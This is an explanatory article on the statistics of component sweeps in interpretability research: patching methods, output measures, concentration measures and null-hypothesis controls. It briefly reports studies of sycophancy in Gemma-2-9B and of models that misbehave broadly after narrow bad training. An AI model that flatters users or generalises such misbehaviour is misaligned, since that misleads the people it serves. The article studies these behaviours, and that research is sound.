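# Statistics for sweeps over thousands of model components when a few drive the effect

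## Component sweeps and the table of effects they produce

In a component sweep, a researcher picks one kind of part in a trained neural network, such as the attention heads of a language model, intervenes on each one in turn, and records how much each intervention changes the model's output. Sweeps are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its answers. Researchers usually run them early in an investigation, when they have no firm hypothesis and want to know which parts deserve a closer look. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this the exploratory mode in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

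Sweeps pose a statistical problem because a sweep over thousands of components typically finds a few large effects and thousands near zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many case studies, a complex behaviour turned out to depend on a small part of the model. The researcher is looking for the few largest effects, positive or negative, which form the tail of the sweep.

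### Heads, neurons and features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

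A neuron is a single unit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the half of each layer that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in total, according to the dimensions listed in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026).

Neurons are awkward things to study, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for the colour blue, for academic citations and for the word "the". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull such mixtures apart. It takes a vector of activations $x$ and rewrites it in two steps:

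$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, but a penalty during training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero on any one input. Each entry is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in activation space. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that these features are not a unique decomposition and that retraining the autoencoder may not reproduce individual features. So unlike a sweep over heads, which covers every head in the model, a sweep over features covers only one of many possible dictionaries.

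### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may rely on its average output as a kind of constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts and so removes only the part that varies between prompts. Another option is to replace the output with the component's output on a different input.

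That last option is a case of activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a clean prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and the text ends with "John gave the bag to", so the correct continuation is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the correct continuation is "John". Both prompts call for a name in the same place, so parts of the model that only detect that a name comes next should behave the same in both runs and drop out of the comparison.

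To test one attention head on this pair, with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the scores of the two names. Say "Mary" scores 3.0 below "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite this head's output with the saved one and let all later layers recompute. Say "Mary" now scores 2.2 below "John".

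The head's effect on this pair is $-2.2 - (-3.0) = 0.8$. Then comes the next head. In general, for a component $c$, a prompt $x$ on which the model runs and a prompt $x'$ that supplies the replacement value, the effect is

$$I(c;\,x,x') = L\big(M(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x'))\big) - L\big(M(x)\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $c(x')$ is the activation of $c$ on $x'$, and $L$ is whatever measure of the output the researcher has chosen. This is the definition Kramár and colleagues use, except that they run it in the opposite direction, with the clean prompt as $x$ and the corrupted one as $x'$.

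The direction of patching determines what a sweep tests. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary to keep it. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B supply the right input. Then restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks C. If either input is enough, restoring A alone makes C work, and corrupting A alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to show that two sweeps over the same components can produce different lists that are both correct.

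Activation patching costs one run of the model per component per prompt pair. Attribution patching avoids that by treating the model as locally linear:

$$\hat{I}(c;\,x,x') = \big(c(x') - c(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L(M(x))}{\partial c}\bigg|_{c=c(x)}$$

A component's estimated effect is the change in its activation multiplied by the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. For GPT-2 XL, with every head at every position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000. However, the estimate assumes a linear relationship, which fits some components badly.

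### What to measure at the output

A language model finishes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities, so the log-probability of a token $r$ with logit $z_r$ is

$$\log p(r) = z_r - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The logit difference is $z_r - z_w$, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. It is also the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, because the normalizing sum in their log-probabilities cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts on the task of naming the recipient. Since $e^{3.56}$ is about 35, the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one on a prompt with that logit difference.

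Logit difference remains the standard measure in patching work, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Components that raise both names equally don't affect it, and contributions to it roughly add up because layers add to the residual stream. But a corrupted run puts high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery. Log-probability hardly moves once the right answer is nearly certain, and it can rise when a component only promotes names in general. Kramár and colleagues nonetheless use negative log-probability for their main results. They object that logit difference depends on which wrong answer one picks, a choice that may not mean much when several continuations are plausible.

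Probability is a poor measure of effect, at least for finding components that work against the right answer, because it can hide that whole side of the tail. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked at a head in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had already shown to lower the right name's score. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's effect on probability was −0.022, which did not stand out from the rest, but its effect on logit difference did.

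### Rows, columns and where the uncertainty comes from

Repeat the intervention for every component on every prompt pair and the results fill a table, with components as rows and prompts (strictly, prompt pairs) as columns. Here is a corner of one, again with invented numbers, in logits:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | … | Prompt 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.9 | … | −0.3 | 0.06 |
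| Neuron 2 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | … | 1.3 | −0.11 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | … | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Neuron 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | … | −0.6 | 0.02 |

Published sweeps often show only the last column. For example, in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the individual effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 1,024 prompt pairs. They reduced the resulting 147,456 cells to one number per head, then kept the 14 heads with the largest effects for further study. Heimersheim and Nanda advise storing patching results with one row per experiment and one column per output measure. If each row also records the component and the prompt, the table above is easy to rebuild.

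The value in a single cell has no uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that a fixed network has no randomness of its own, so the same prompt and the same intervention give the same output every time. The rows are usually not a sample from a larger population either, since the 144 heads are all the heads GPT-2 small has.

The prompts are a sample. Wang and colleagues generated theirs by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and items, and a different draw would have given different columns. The researcher wants to know each component's average effect over every prompt the generator could produce, and estimates it from the average over the prompts drawn. This estimate improves with more prompts but not with more components, which only add rows. The conclusion extends only to the kind of prompt the templates can make, no matter how many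 are drawn.

The columns can differ a lot. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small, and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. Some of the variation has simple causes. In Nanda's example, a fixed bias in the model favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the total difference, whatever the sentence is about. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped cancels this bias, but it remains in the result from a single pair.

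The computation required for large models still pushes researchers towards tables with few columns. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate node, so a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single prompt pair. Even on much smaller models, they did many of their experiments on single pairs, partly because the true effects take so much computation. The resulting table has a huge number of rows but only one column, so it gives exact effects for that pair and no information about how they vary over others.

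### Standard errors, p-values, intervals and power

The standard error of a row mean measures how far that mean would typically fall from the true average if one repeatedly drew new sets of prompts. With $n$ independent prompts and a standard deviation of $s$ across the row, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many prompts halves it.

The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 of 100 such intervals would contain the true value. This holds if the researcher chose the component and the number of prompts in advance. As Asiaee stresses, it no longer holds if the researcher checks the result as it comes in and stops when it looks good.

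A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis states precisely what it means for a component to have no effect of interest. For now, we take it to be that the component's true average effect is zero, though other choices are possible. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because that also depends on how common real effects are.

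Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true effect of a given size. If a neuron chosen beforehand has a true effect of 0.5 logits, with a standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has more than 99% power with 100 prompts. With 10 prompts, its power is about 35%.

### An example sweep and four questions

In a hypothetical sweep, a researcher patches 10,000 neurons one at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run on 100 prompt pairs and records the change in logit difference. Each neuron's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, so its mean effect has a standard error of 0.1. Five neurons have a true average effect of 0.5, enough to multiply the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.6. The other 9,995 have a true average effect of zero. The errors are roughly normal and, for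 simplicity, independent across neurons. Real sweeps use the same prompts for every neuron, so one odd prompt can shift many of the means together.

The researcher sees none of the true values, only 10,000 means, and can ask four different things of them.

1. Is there any effect at all? A "yes" means that at least one neuron matters, and it need not reveal which.
2. Which neurons carry it? An answer here is a list, and the list can be wrong about some of its members and right about the rest.
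3. How large are the effects? The 0.1 standard error describes a neuron picked in advance, and a neuron picked because its mean was large is a different case.
4. What did the sweep miss? A neuron left off the list may have no effect, or one too small for 100 prompts to show. At a standard error of 0.1, a true effect of 0.1 looks much like zero.

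## How concentrated component effects are

The example sweep assumes that five neurons out of 10,000 carry the whole effect. Some published results are more concentrated, while in others the ten top-ranked components together account for a few percent. Much of the difference comes from how researchers ranked the components and what total they compared them with.

### Early sweeps over attention heads

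Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. In the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 heads changed the score significantly when zeroed (p < 0.01), and the score rose for four of those eight. The largest drop from zeroing a single head was 0.53 points.

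The translation model still needed far more than eight heads. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% before quality dropped sharply. The figure was about 40% for BERT, an older language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing one head can have almost no effect because other heads do the same job, so a table of single effects can make a model seem to depend on fewer parts than it does.

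They also pruned a smaller translation model at different points in its training. When they pruned it after one or two passes through the data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the unpruned model's score. In that model, at least, some heads came to matter more than others during training.

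Some later studies of heads found more concentrated effects. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top-ranked heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero on a rule-learning task, while in the control condition this happened only after almost all heads were removed. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used a model's weights to group its heads into communities whose members are strongly connected to each other. One community contained all five of the model's induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Removing that community reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text by 94.7%, though this figure doesn't show how the effect is divided among its heads.

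### Critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) masked three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, and the model stopped producing usable language. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 22,400. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

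The researchers ranked the neurons first rather than testing a billion of them one by one. They fed the model a 30-token passage, added random noise to the vectors representing its tokens 100 times, and ranked every neuron by how much its activation changed on average. Then they set neurons to zero cumulatively, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This finds the shortest run from the top of the ranking that breaks the model, but a smaller set that isn't such a run could also break it.

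The procedure worked on all 21 models tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and needed between 3 and 45 neurons. The damage varied widely between models. The paper's most quoted figure, a rise of 20 orders of magnitude, came from Gemma-7B, not the 72B model, while Qwen2.5-32B needed 45 neurons to go from 7 to about 100. Most of the critical neurons were outputs of the down-projection, the matrix that maps an MLP's hidden activations to an update to the residual stream.

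Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 neurons as controls in three models of about 70 billion parameters. They chose the neurons at random (averaging over ten draws), by activation size or by gradient size, and perplexity rose only modestly in each case. Attribution patching also relies on a local slope, so it could presumably miss influential neurons as the gradient ranking did.

The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B have small effects individually but an enormous effect together. Masking any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, masking any three raised it to at most 24.9, and masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A sweep that removes one component at a time would therefore show a rise of only 1 to 3% for each neuron. The experiment is strong evidence that the model can't do without this small group, but much weaker evidence that single effects are concentrated.

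In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tried a similar approach on two models that describe images, each with about 7 billion parameters. Masking five neurons in one type of MLP matrix collapsed LLaVA-1.5 for all ten kinds of object they tested. Collapsing InstructBLIP took between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. But they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation size times gradient, so part of the difference may come from the ranking.

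### Super weights and their failed replications

A super weight is a single number in a weight matrix, which makes it a smaller unit than any component in an ordinary sweep. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one super weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69%.

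Because size is a poor guide to super weights, Yu and colleagues located them by the activations they produce. They ran a single prompt and looked for a layer where the down-projection's input and output each contained an extreme value. The positions of the two values give the column and row of the suspected super weight. They set that weight to zero and repeated the search until the extreme activations were mostly gone. No model they examined had more than six super weights.

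Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested ten models. In five, they zeroed the coordinates the original work had identified, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights, and perplexity changed by less than 0.2%. They concluded that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models.

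That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the two groups of models differed in both selection rule and architecture. The five null results show that the largest weights are dispensable, which the control with 7,000 weights had already suggested. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) notes that super weights need not be the largest. Qin and colleagues also tested one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found that 11 neurons were enough to raise its perplexity from 12 to about 400. The model therefore did have a small critical set, which ranking weights by size did not find.

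*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) is a better test of the limits of the phenomenon. It adapts the original activation rule to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. All four models had candidate super weights, but zeroing them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Some candidates appeared with the original demonstration prompt but not in the average over 100 varied prompts. Wesel suggests that training penalties which spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks keep any single weight from becoming indispensable, but this is untested.

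Super weights exist in the dense models where researchers found them by their activations, but they appear to be absent from some mixture-of-experts models. Both super weights and the critical neurons affect a model's ability to produce language at all. Most sweeps measure one behaviour, and disabling a component that the whole model depends on will break that behaviour too.

### When the top-ranked components account for little

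Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and zeroed each of 96 heads in six layers. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Removing the top ten heads together produced 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer for agreement out of warmth, 1.6% for approval-seeking and 1.7% for conflict avoidance.

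These percentages are small partly because the denominator is so large. A full layer also contains an MLP, and zeroing its output disrupts much more than sycophancy. The percentages show that ten heads have far less effect than a full layer, but they don't measure how unequal the heads' effects are. Measuring that would require dividing instead by the sum of the 96 single-head effects or by the effect of removing all 96 heads together.

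Adding up the effects of removing single components can overstate or understate the effect of removing them together. For agreement out of warmth, Jain and colleagues found that removing the six priority heads together had an effect of 0.006, although their single effects added up to 0.032. For the top ten heads, the joint effect of 0.070 was close to the sum of 0.072. For the other two kinds of agreement, the joint effect of the top ten was 27 to 48% larger than the sum.

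*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports an even flatter result from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The task was to predict which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704, meaning it ranked a gene that responds above one that doesn't with probability 0.704. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 of its 324 attention heads left the AUROC between 0.701 and 0.704, with no significant drop. Removing 20 heads at random lowered it significantly, to 0.697.

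The top heads did worse than random ones because Kendiukhov ranked heads by how well their attention patterns matched a database of known gene regulation, not by their effects. Removing the top-ranked heads moved the model's outputs 23 times as much as removing random ones, so the interventions did reach the model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agreement with the database does not identify the heads this prediction depends on. Kendiukhov also concludes that the relevant computation is spread across the network. Zeroing all 18 heads in one layer, or the MLPs in three layers, also left the score at 0.704, which fits that conclusion. It would also fit a prediction that hardly depends on these parts, in which case there is little effect to be concentrated or spread out. The variance of each gene's activity, which requires no model, predicts the responses with an AUROC of 0.881.

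### Measures of concentration

Suppose a sweep over ten components gives these effects, in logits:

2.0, 1.0, −0.9, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1

Write $|e_{(1)}|$ for the largest absolute effect, $|e_{(2)}|$ for the next, and so on down to $|e_{(N)}|$. The top-$k$ share is the fraction of the total absolute effect that belongs to the $k$ largest:

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |e_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |e_{(i)}|}$$

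The absolute effects add up to 5.0 and the three largest to 3.9, so the top-3 share is 78%. It is easy to understand but depends on the choice of $k$. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes in the whole list:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (N+1-2i)\,|e_{(i)}|}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} |e_{(i)}|}$$

It is 0 when all effects are equal and $(N-1)/N$ when one component has everything, which is 0.9 for a list of ten. Here it is 28/50, or 0.56. The participation ratio turns the same information into an effective number of components:

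$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i |e_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

It runs from 1, when one component has everything, to $N$, when all are equal. For this list it is 25/6.02, or about 4.2.

The Hill estimate describes only the tail. If the probability of an absolute effect larger than $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$, then $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Its estimate from the $k$ largest effects is

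$$\hat{\alpha} = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{|e_{(i)}|}{|e_{(k+1)}|}\right]^{-1}$$

Ten effects are far too few to estimate the tail exponent. The estimate is 2.2 with $k = 2$ and 0.7 with $k = 3$, and an exponent of 0.7 would imply a distribution with an infinite mean. The formula also gives a number even when the tail doesn't follow a power law.

Shares are easiest to get wrong when the effects have mixed signs. The signed effects in the list add up to 2.4, and the two largest positive effects add up to 3.0, so those two components would appear to explain 125% of the effect. If the third effect were −2.9 instead of −0.9, the total would fall to 0.4 and the same two components would appear to explain 750%. Using absolute values keeps shares at or below 100%, but the shares no longer measure contributions to the net effect. Reporting positive and negative effects separately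 is clearest.

Effects can also cancel within a row of the table, when a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others. When Michel and colleagues scored heads by gradients, they found it crucial to take absolute values before averaging over examples.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a copying task, chose the five with the largest effects on 100 prompts, and measured them again on 100 others. On average, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412. For heads drawn at random from all 144, the average was 0.029. From these averages, the effects of the five heads sum to about 2.1 and those of all 144 to about 4.2, so 3.5% of the heads account for roughly half of the signed total. Their share of the absolute total must be smaller, because some random sets of heads had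 a negative average, which means some heads have negative effects. About two thirds of the five heads' effect also appeared on an unrelated arithmetic task, so much of this concentration may have little to do with copying.

Noise distorts all of these measures. In the example sweep, the measured means of the 9,995 neurons with no true effect have an average absolute value of 0.08, for a total of about 800. The absolute values for the five neurons with a true effect total about 2.5, so their measured share is 0.3% instead of 100%. The participation ratio is about 6,300 instead of 5. Raising the measured share to one half would take about ten million prompts.

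In a small sweep, noise can also look like concentration. The eight largest changes that Michel and colleagues measured in the encoder make up about 30% of the total absolute change over its 96 heads. If the measurements were only normally distributed noise around zero, the eight largest would still make up about 22%.

### Three shapes that look alike in a histogram

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored heads in six language models and found a few with large positive scores, most near zero and a tail of negative scores. The scores measure each head's contribution to the right answer's logit, not the effect of ablating the head, but many sweeps produce a similar histogram. People often call such results heavy-tailed, a term that covers at least three different situations.

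The example sweep has a few outliers on a null background. Nearly all true effects are zero, and the spread among most of the measured effects is measurement error. The right number of components to report is five.

If effect sizes follow a smooth power law, there is no gap between important and unimportant components. The sixth component is only a little weaker than the fifth, so ending a list at the top five is a matter of convenience. With an exponent of 1.5, the top 1% of components hold about 22% of the total absolute effect, and the largest effect in a sweep grows about 4.6-fold when the sweep covers ten times as many components.

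An effect can also be spread over many components, each with a small but real contribution. Noise will push some of them to the top of the ranking in any one sweep, and a histogram from a few prompts may look much like one in which most components have no effect.

Running more prompts separates these cases, provided the researcher has kept the full table and can calculate standard errors. In the example sweep, going from 100 prompts to 1,600 cuts the standard deviation of the background from 0.1 to 0.025. If the true effects were instead spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured spread would fall only from 0.112 to 0.056. The difference between 0.112 and 0.1 is hard to detect at 100 prompts if the standard errors are even slightly uncertain, but the difference between 0.056 and 0.025 at 1,600 is much clearer. Under a power law with exponent 1.5, cutting the standard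 error to a quarter would raise roughly eight times as many components above the noise, whereas with a null background the same five would stand out.

Another test is to compare components' effects on two separate sets of prompts. If the background is null, a component's effect on one set should not predict its effect on the other, except for the few outliers. Huang found a rank correlation of 0.974 between two sets over all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Five outliers could not produce that correlation, so most of the small effects in that sweep must be real. A literal null background therefore describes these heads poorly on this task, even though five of them account for half the signed total.

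One can distinguish a power law from other smooth shapes by fitting several distributions to the tail and comparing their likelihoods. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) did this for weight matrices and found some in which a power law fitted significantly better than an exponential. That comparison rules out a thin tail but not a log-normal distribution, which often fits such data as well as a power law does. The test also needs many points in the tail. The top tenth of a sweep over 144 heads is only 14 heads, so the test is more practical for sweeps over neurons or sparse-autoencoder features.

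These checks all start from the effects of single components, so they miss components that back each other up. Removing components in groups addresses this. If a behaviour survives the removal of everything outside the top few, the effect really is concentrated in those few. If it fails, the behaviour also depends on some components that looked unimportant on their own, as happened when Michel and colleagues removed heads beyond the first 20%.

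## What counts as no effect

In the example sweep, 9,995 neurons have an average effect of exactly zero, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In real networks, components all write to the same residual stream and later layers read from it, so removing almost any active component shifts the output slightly. Most components therefore have a nonzero average effect, and whether a test rejects the hypothesis of exactly zero effect depends mostly on the number of prompts.

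Suppose a neuron changes the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts. This multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.01, which hardly matters. With 100 prompts, a two-sided test at the 5% level flags the neuron about 5% of the time, about as often as it would flag a neuron with no effect. With about 78,500 prompts, it flags the neuron 80% of the time, and with a million, the neuron's mean is typically ten standard errors from zero. With enough prompts, the test would flag nearly every component in the network.

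Researchers can test four other null hypotheses instead, and rejecting each one supports a different conclusion:

| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|
| The effect is no larger than a stated minimum | The effect is large enough to matter, by a standard fixed in advance |
| The effect is no larger than that of random components, or of random components in the same layers | These components matter more than others in the same network |
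| The effect is no larger than in a network with randomised weights | The result depends on what the network learned |
| The effect lies below a stated quantile of a reference distribution | The component or group outranks a stated share of the reference cases |

### A stated minimum

Let $\mu$ be a component's true average effect and $\delta$ the smallest effect worth reporting. The null hypothesis is $|\mu| \le \delta$. If the measured mean is $m$ and $\delta$ is at least as large as the standard error (SE), a test at the 5% level rejects when

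$$|m| > \delta + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ in the example sweep, the threshold is 0.364. A neuron chosen beforehand with a true effect of 0.5 passes it about 91% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the test against zero. But the neuron with an effect of 0.01 will almost never appear on the list, however many prompts the researcher adds.

Choosing $\delta$, the minimum effect that counts, is hard because no calculation supplies it. Converting logits to odds can help. An effect of 0.2 logits multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.22, and a researcher can decide whether that is worth explaining. The researcher has to choose $\delta$ before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to set it just below the effect of a favourite neuron.

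*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a physics example of why a minimum effect size is useful. The task was to infer a missing conserved quantity from an imbalance between measured inputs and outputs. Testing for significance alone produced false alarms from small calibration errors when nothing was missing. Requiring the imbalance to exceed the scale of the noise eliminated them, and the method still estimated a hidden charge as 1.192 when its true value was 1.200.

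### Random and layer-matched heads

A minimum is an absolute standard. Comparing a component with others in the same network gives a relative one, as Huang did for the five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest effects on copying. In each prompt, the model read four common words followed by the first three again, and the right continuation was the fourth. On the 100 prompts not used to choose the heads, their average effect of 0.412 nats had a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so 0.412 nats cuts the probability by about a third.)

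The average of 0.029 for random heads came from 1,000 sets of five drawn from all 144 heads, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five but excluded those five. These layer-matched sets averaged 0.051, with 90% between 0.001 and 0.098. No set of either kind reached 0.412, so both p-values were 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws allow.

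Matching by layer matters because four of the five heads are in the first two layers. All later layers build on these two, so early heads may have larger effects on any task. The two controls also differ in that about 16% of random sets of five contain at least one of the chosen heads, which makes the random control slightly too strict.

Some studies draw only one random control set, which can be badly misleading. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 ways of finding attention heads that look at the relevant part of an image. Each method picked 100 heads in a model that answers questions about images. They forced those heads to attend either to the region with the right answer or to a wrong region, and measured how much the probability of the right answer differed between the two. Individual random sets, matched to the selected heads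 by layer, scored from −0.34 to 0.84. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, and none clearly beat its controls. Two earlier papers on such heads had each used a single random set, so the same heads could have looked excellent or useless depending on which set was drawn.

The same 12 sets did better on a different test, in which Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image. Two sets scored about 0.12, 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random sets. The result held against random heads matched for how much they attend to the image. The tested heads are apparently necessary for the model to process the image, even though redirecting them steers its answers no better than redirecting other heads.

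Measuring an effect in standard deviations of the controls can mislead when a few components matter enormously, because one draw that includes such a component can change the standard deviation a lot. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a few random sets of neurons included ones the model depends on heavily, so the spread of the controls kept growing as the number of draws increased. The paper therefore reported the difference from the average control in nats. It also counted how many of its chosen sets beat all 320 random sets, which was 8 of 16 at the end of training. Counting the control sets that reach the observed value works for any shape of distribution.

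A control should also resemble the candidate in any other property that might explain the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and traces the misbehaviour to a small subspace of the residual stream. Removing any subspace does some damage, so the null hypothesis was that removing a random subspace of the same dimension would reduce the misbehaviour as much. Removing a random one reduced it by only 0.7%, with an interval from −7.0 to 7.6%. But the model uses the suspected subspace much more than a random one, and the study had no control matched for use. It also tested only one random subspace, as the paper acknowledges.

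### Candidates picked for being large

Huang's held-out prompts guard against choosing heads that ranked high on the first 100 prompts by chance. But the five heads still came from the top of the ranking. If heads differ in their true effects and the ranking is stable, the top five will beat random sets almost automatically.

Suppose the true effects of 144 heads follow a bell curve with no outliers, and the sweep ranks them correctly. The top five then average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Averages of five random heads have a standard deviation of about 0.44 on the same scale, so the top five lie nearly five of these smaller standard deviations above the mean. Practically no random set would match them, even though no head is an outlier. Huang's p-value of 0.001 therefore shows that heads differ reproducibly, which the rank correlation of 0.974 between the two sets of prompts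 had already shown.

The size of the gap is more informative. The range of Huang's random sets implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.044, which puts the five heads almost nine standard deviations above the random average. A bell curve would put them about five above. Random sets don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the comparison suggests the heads have a heavy tail.

A coding mistake that Huang found shows how little the p-value alone can guarantee. Researchers remove heads with hooks, pieces of code that change activations while the model runs. The hook in an existing implementation zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, but by that point the layer has already mixed its 12 heads together, so the slice contains parts of all of them. The correct hook removes the head's output before the mixing. The effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of only 0.057,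 and their top fives had no head in common. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have no top-five head in common about 84% of the time, so the faulty ranking was close to useless as a guide to the correct one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001.

Huang does not report testing the faulty hook's top five "heads" against random sets, but they would probably have passed. The faulty hook does the same thing to the network every time, so its largest effects on one set of prompts should also be large on another. Passing the test would not have revealed that the code was removing something other than heads.

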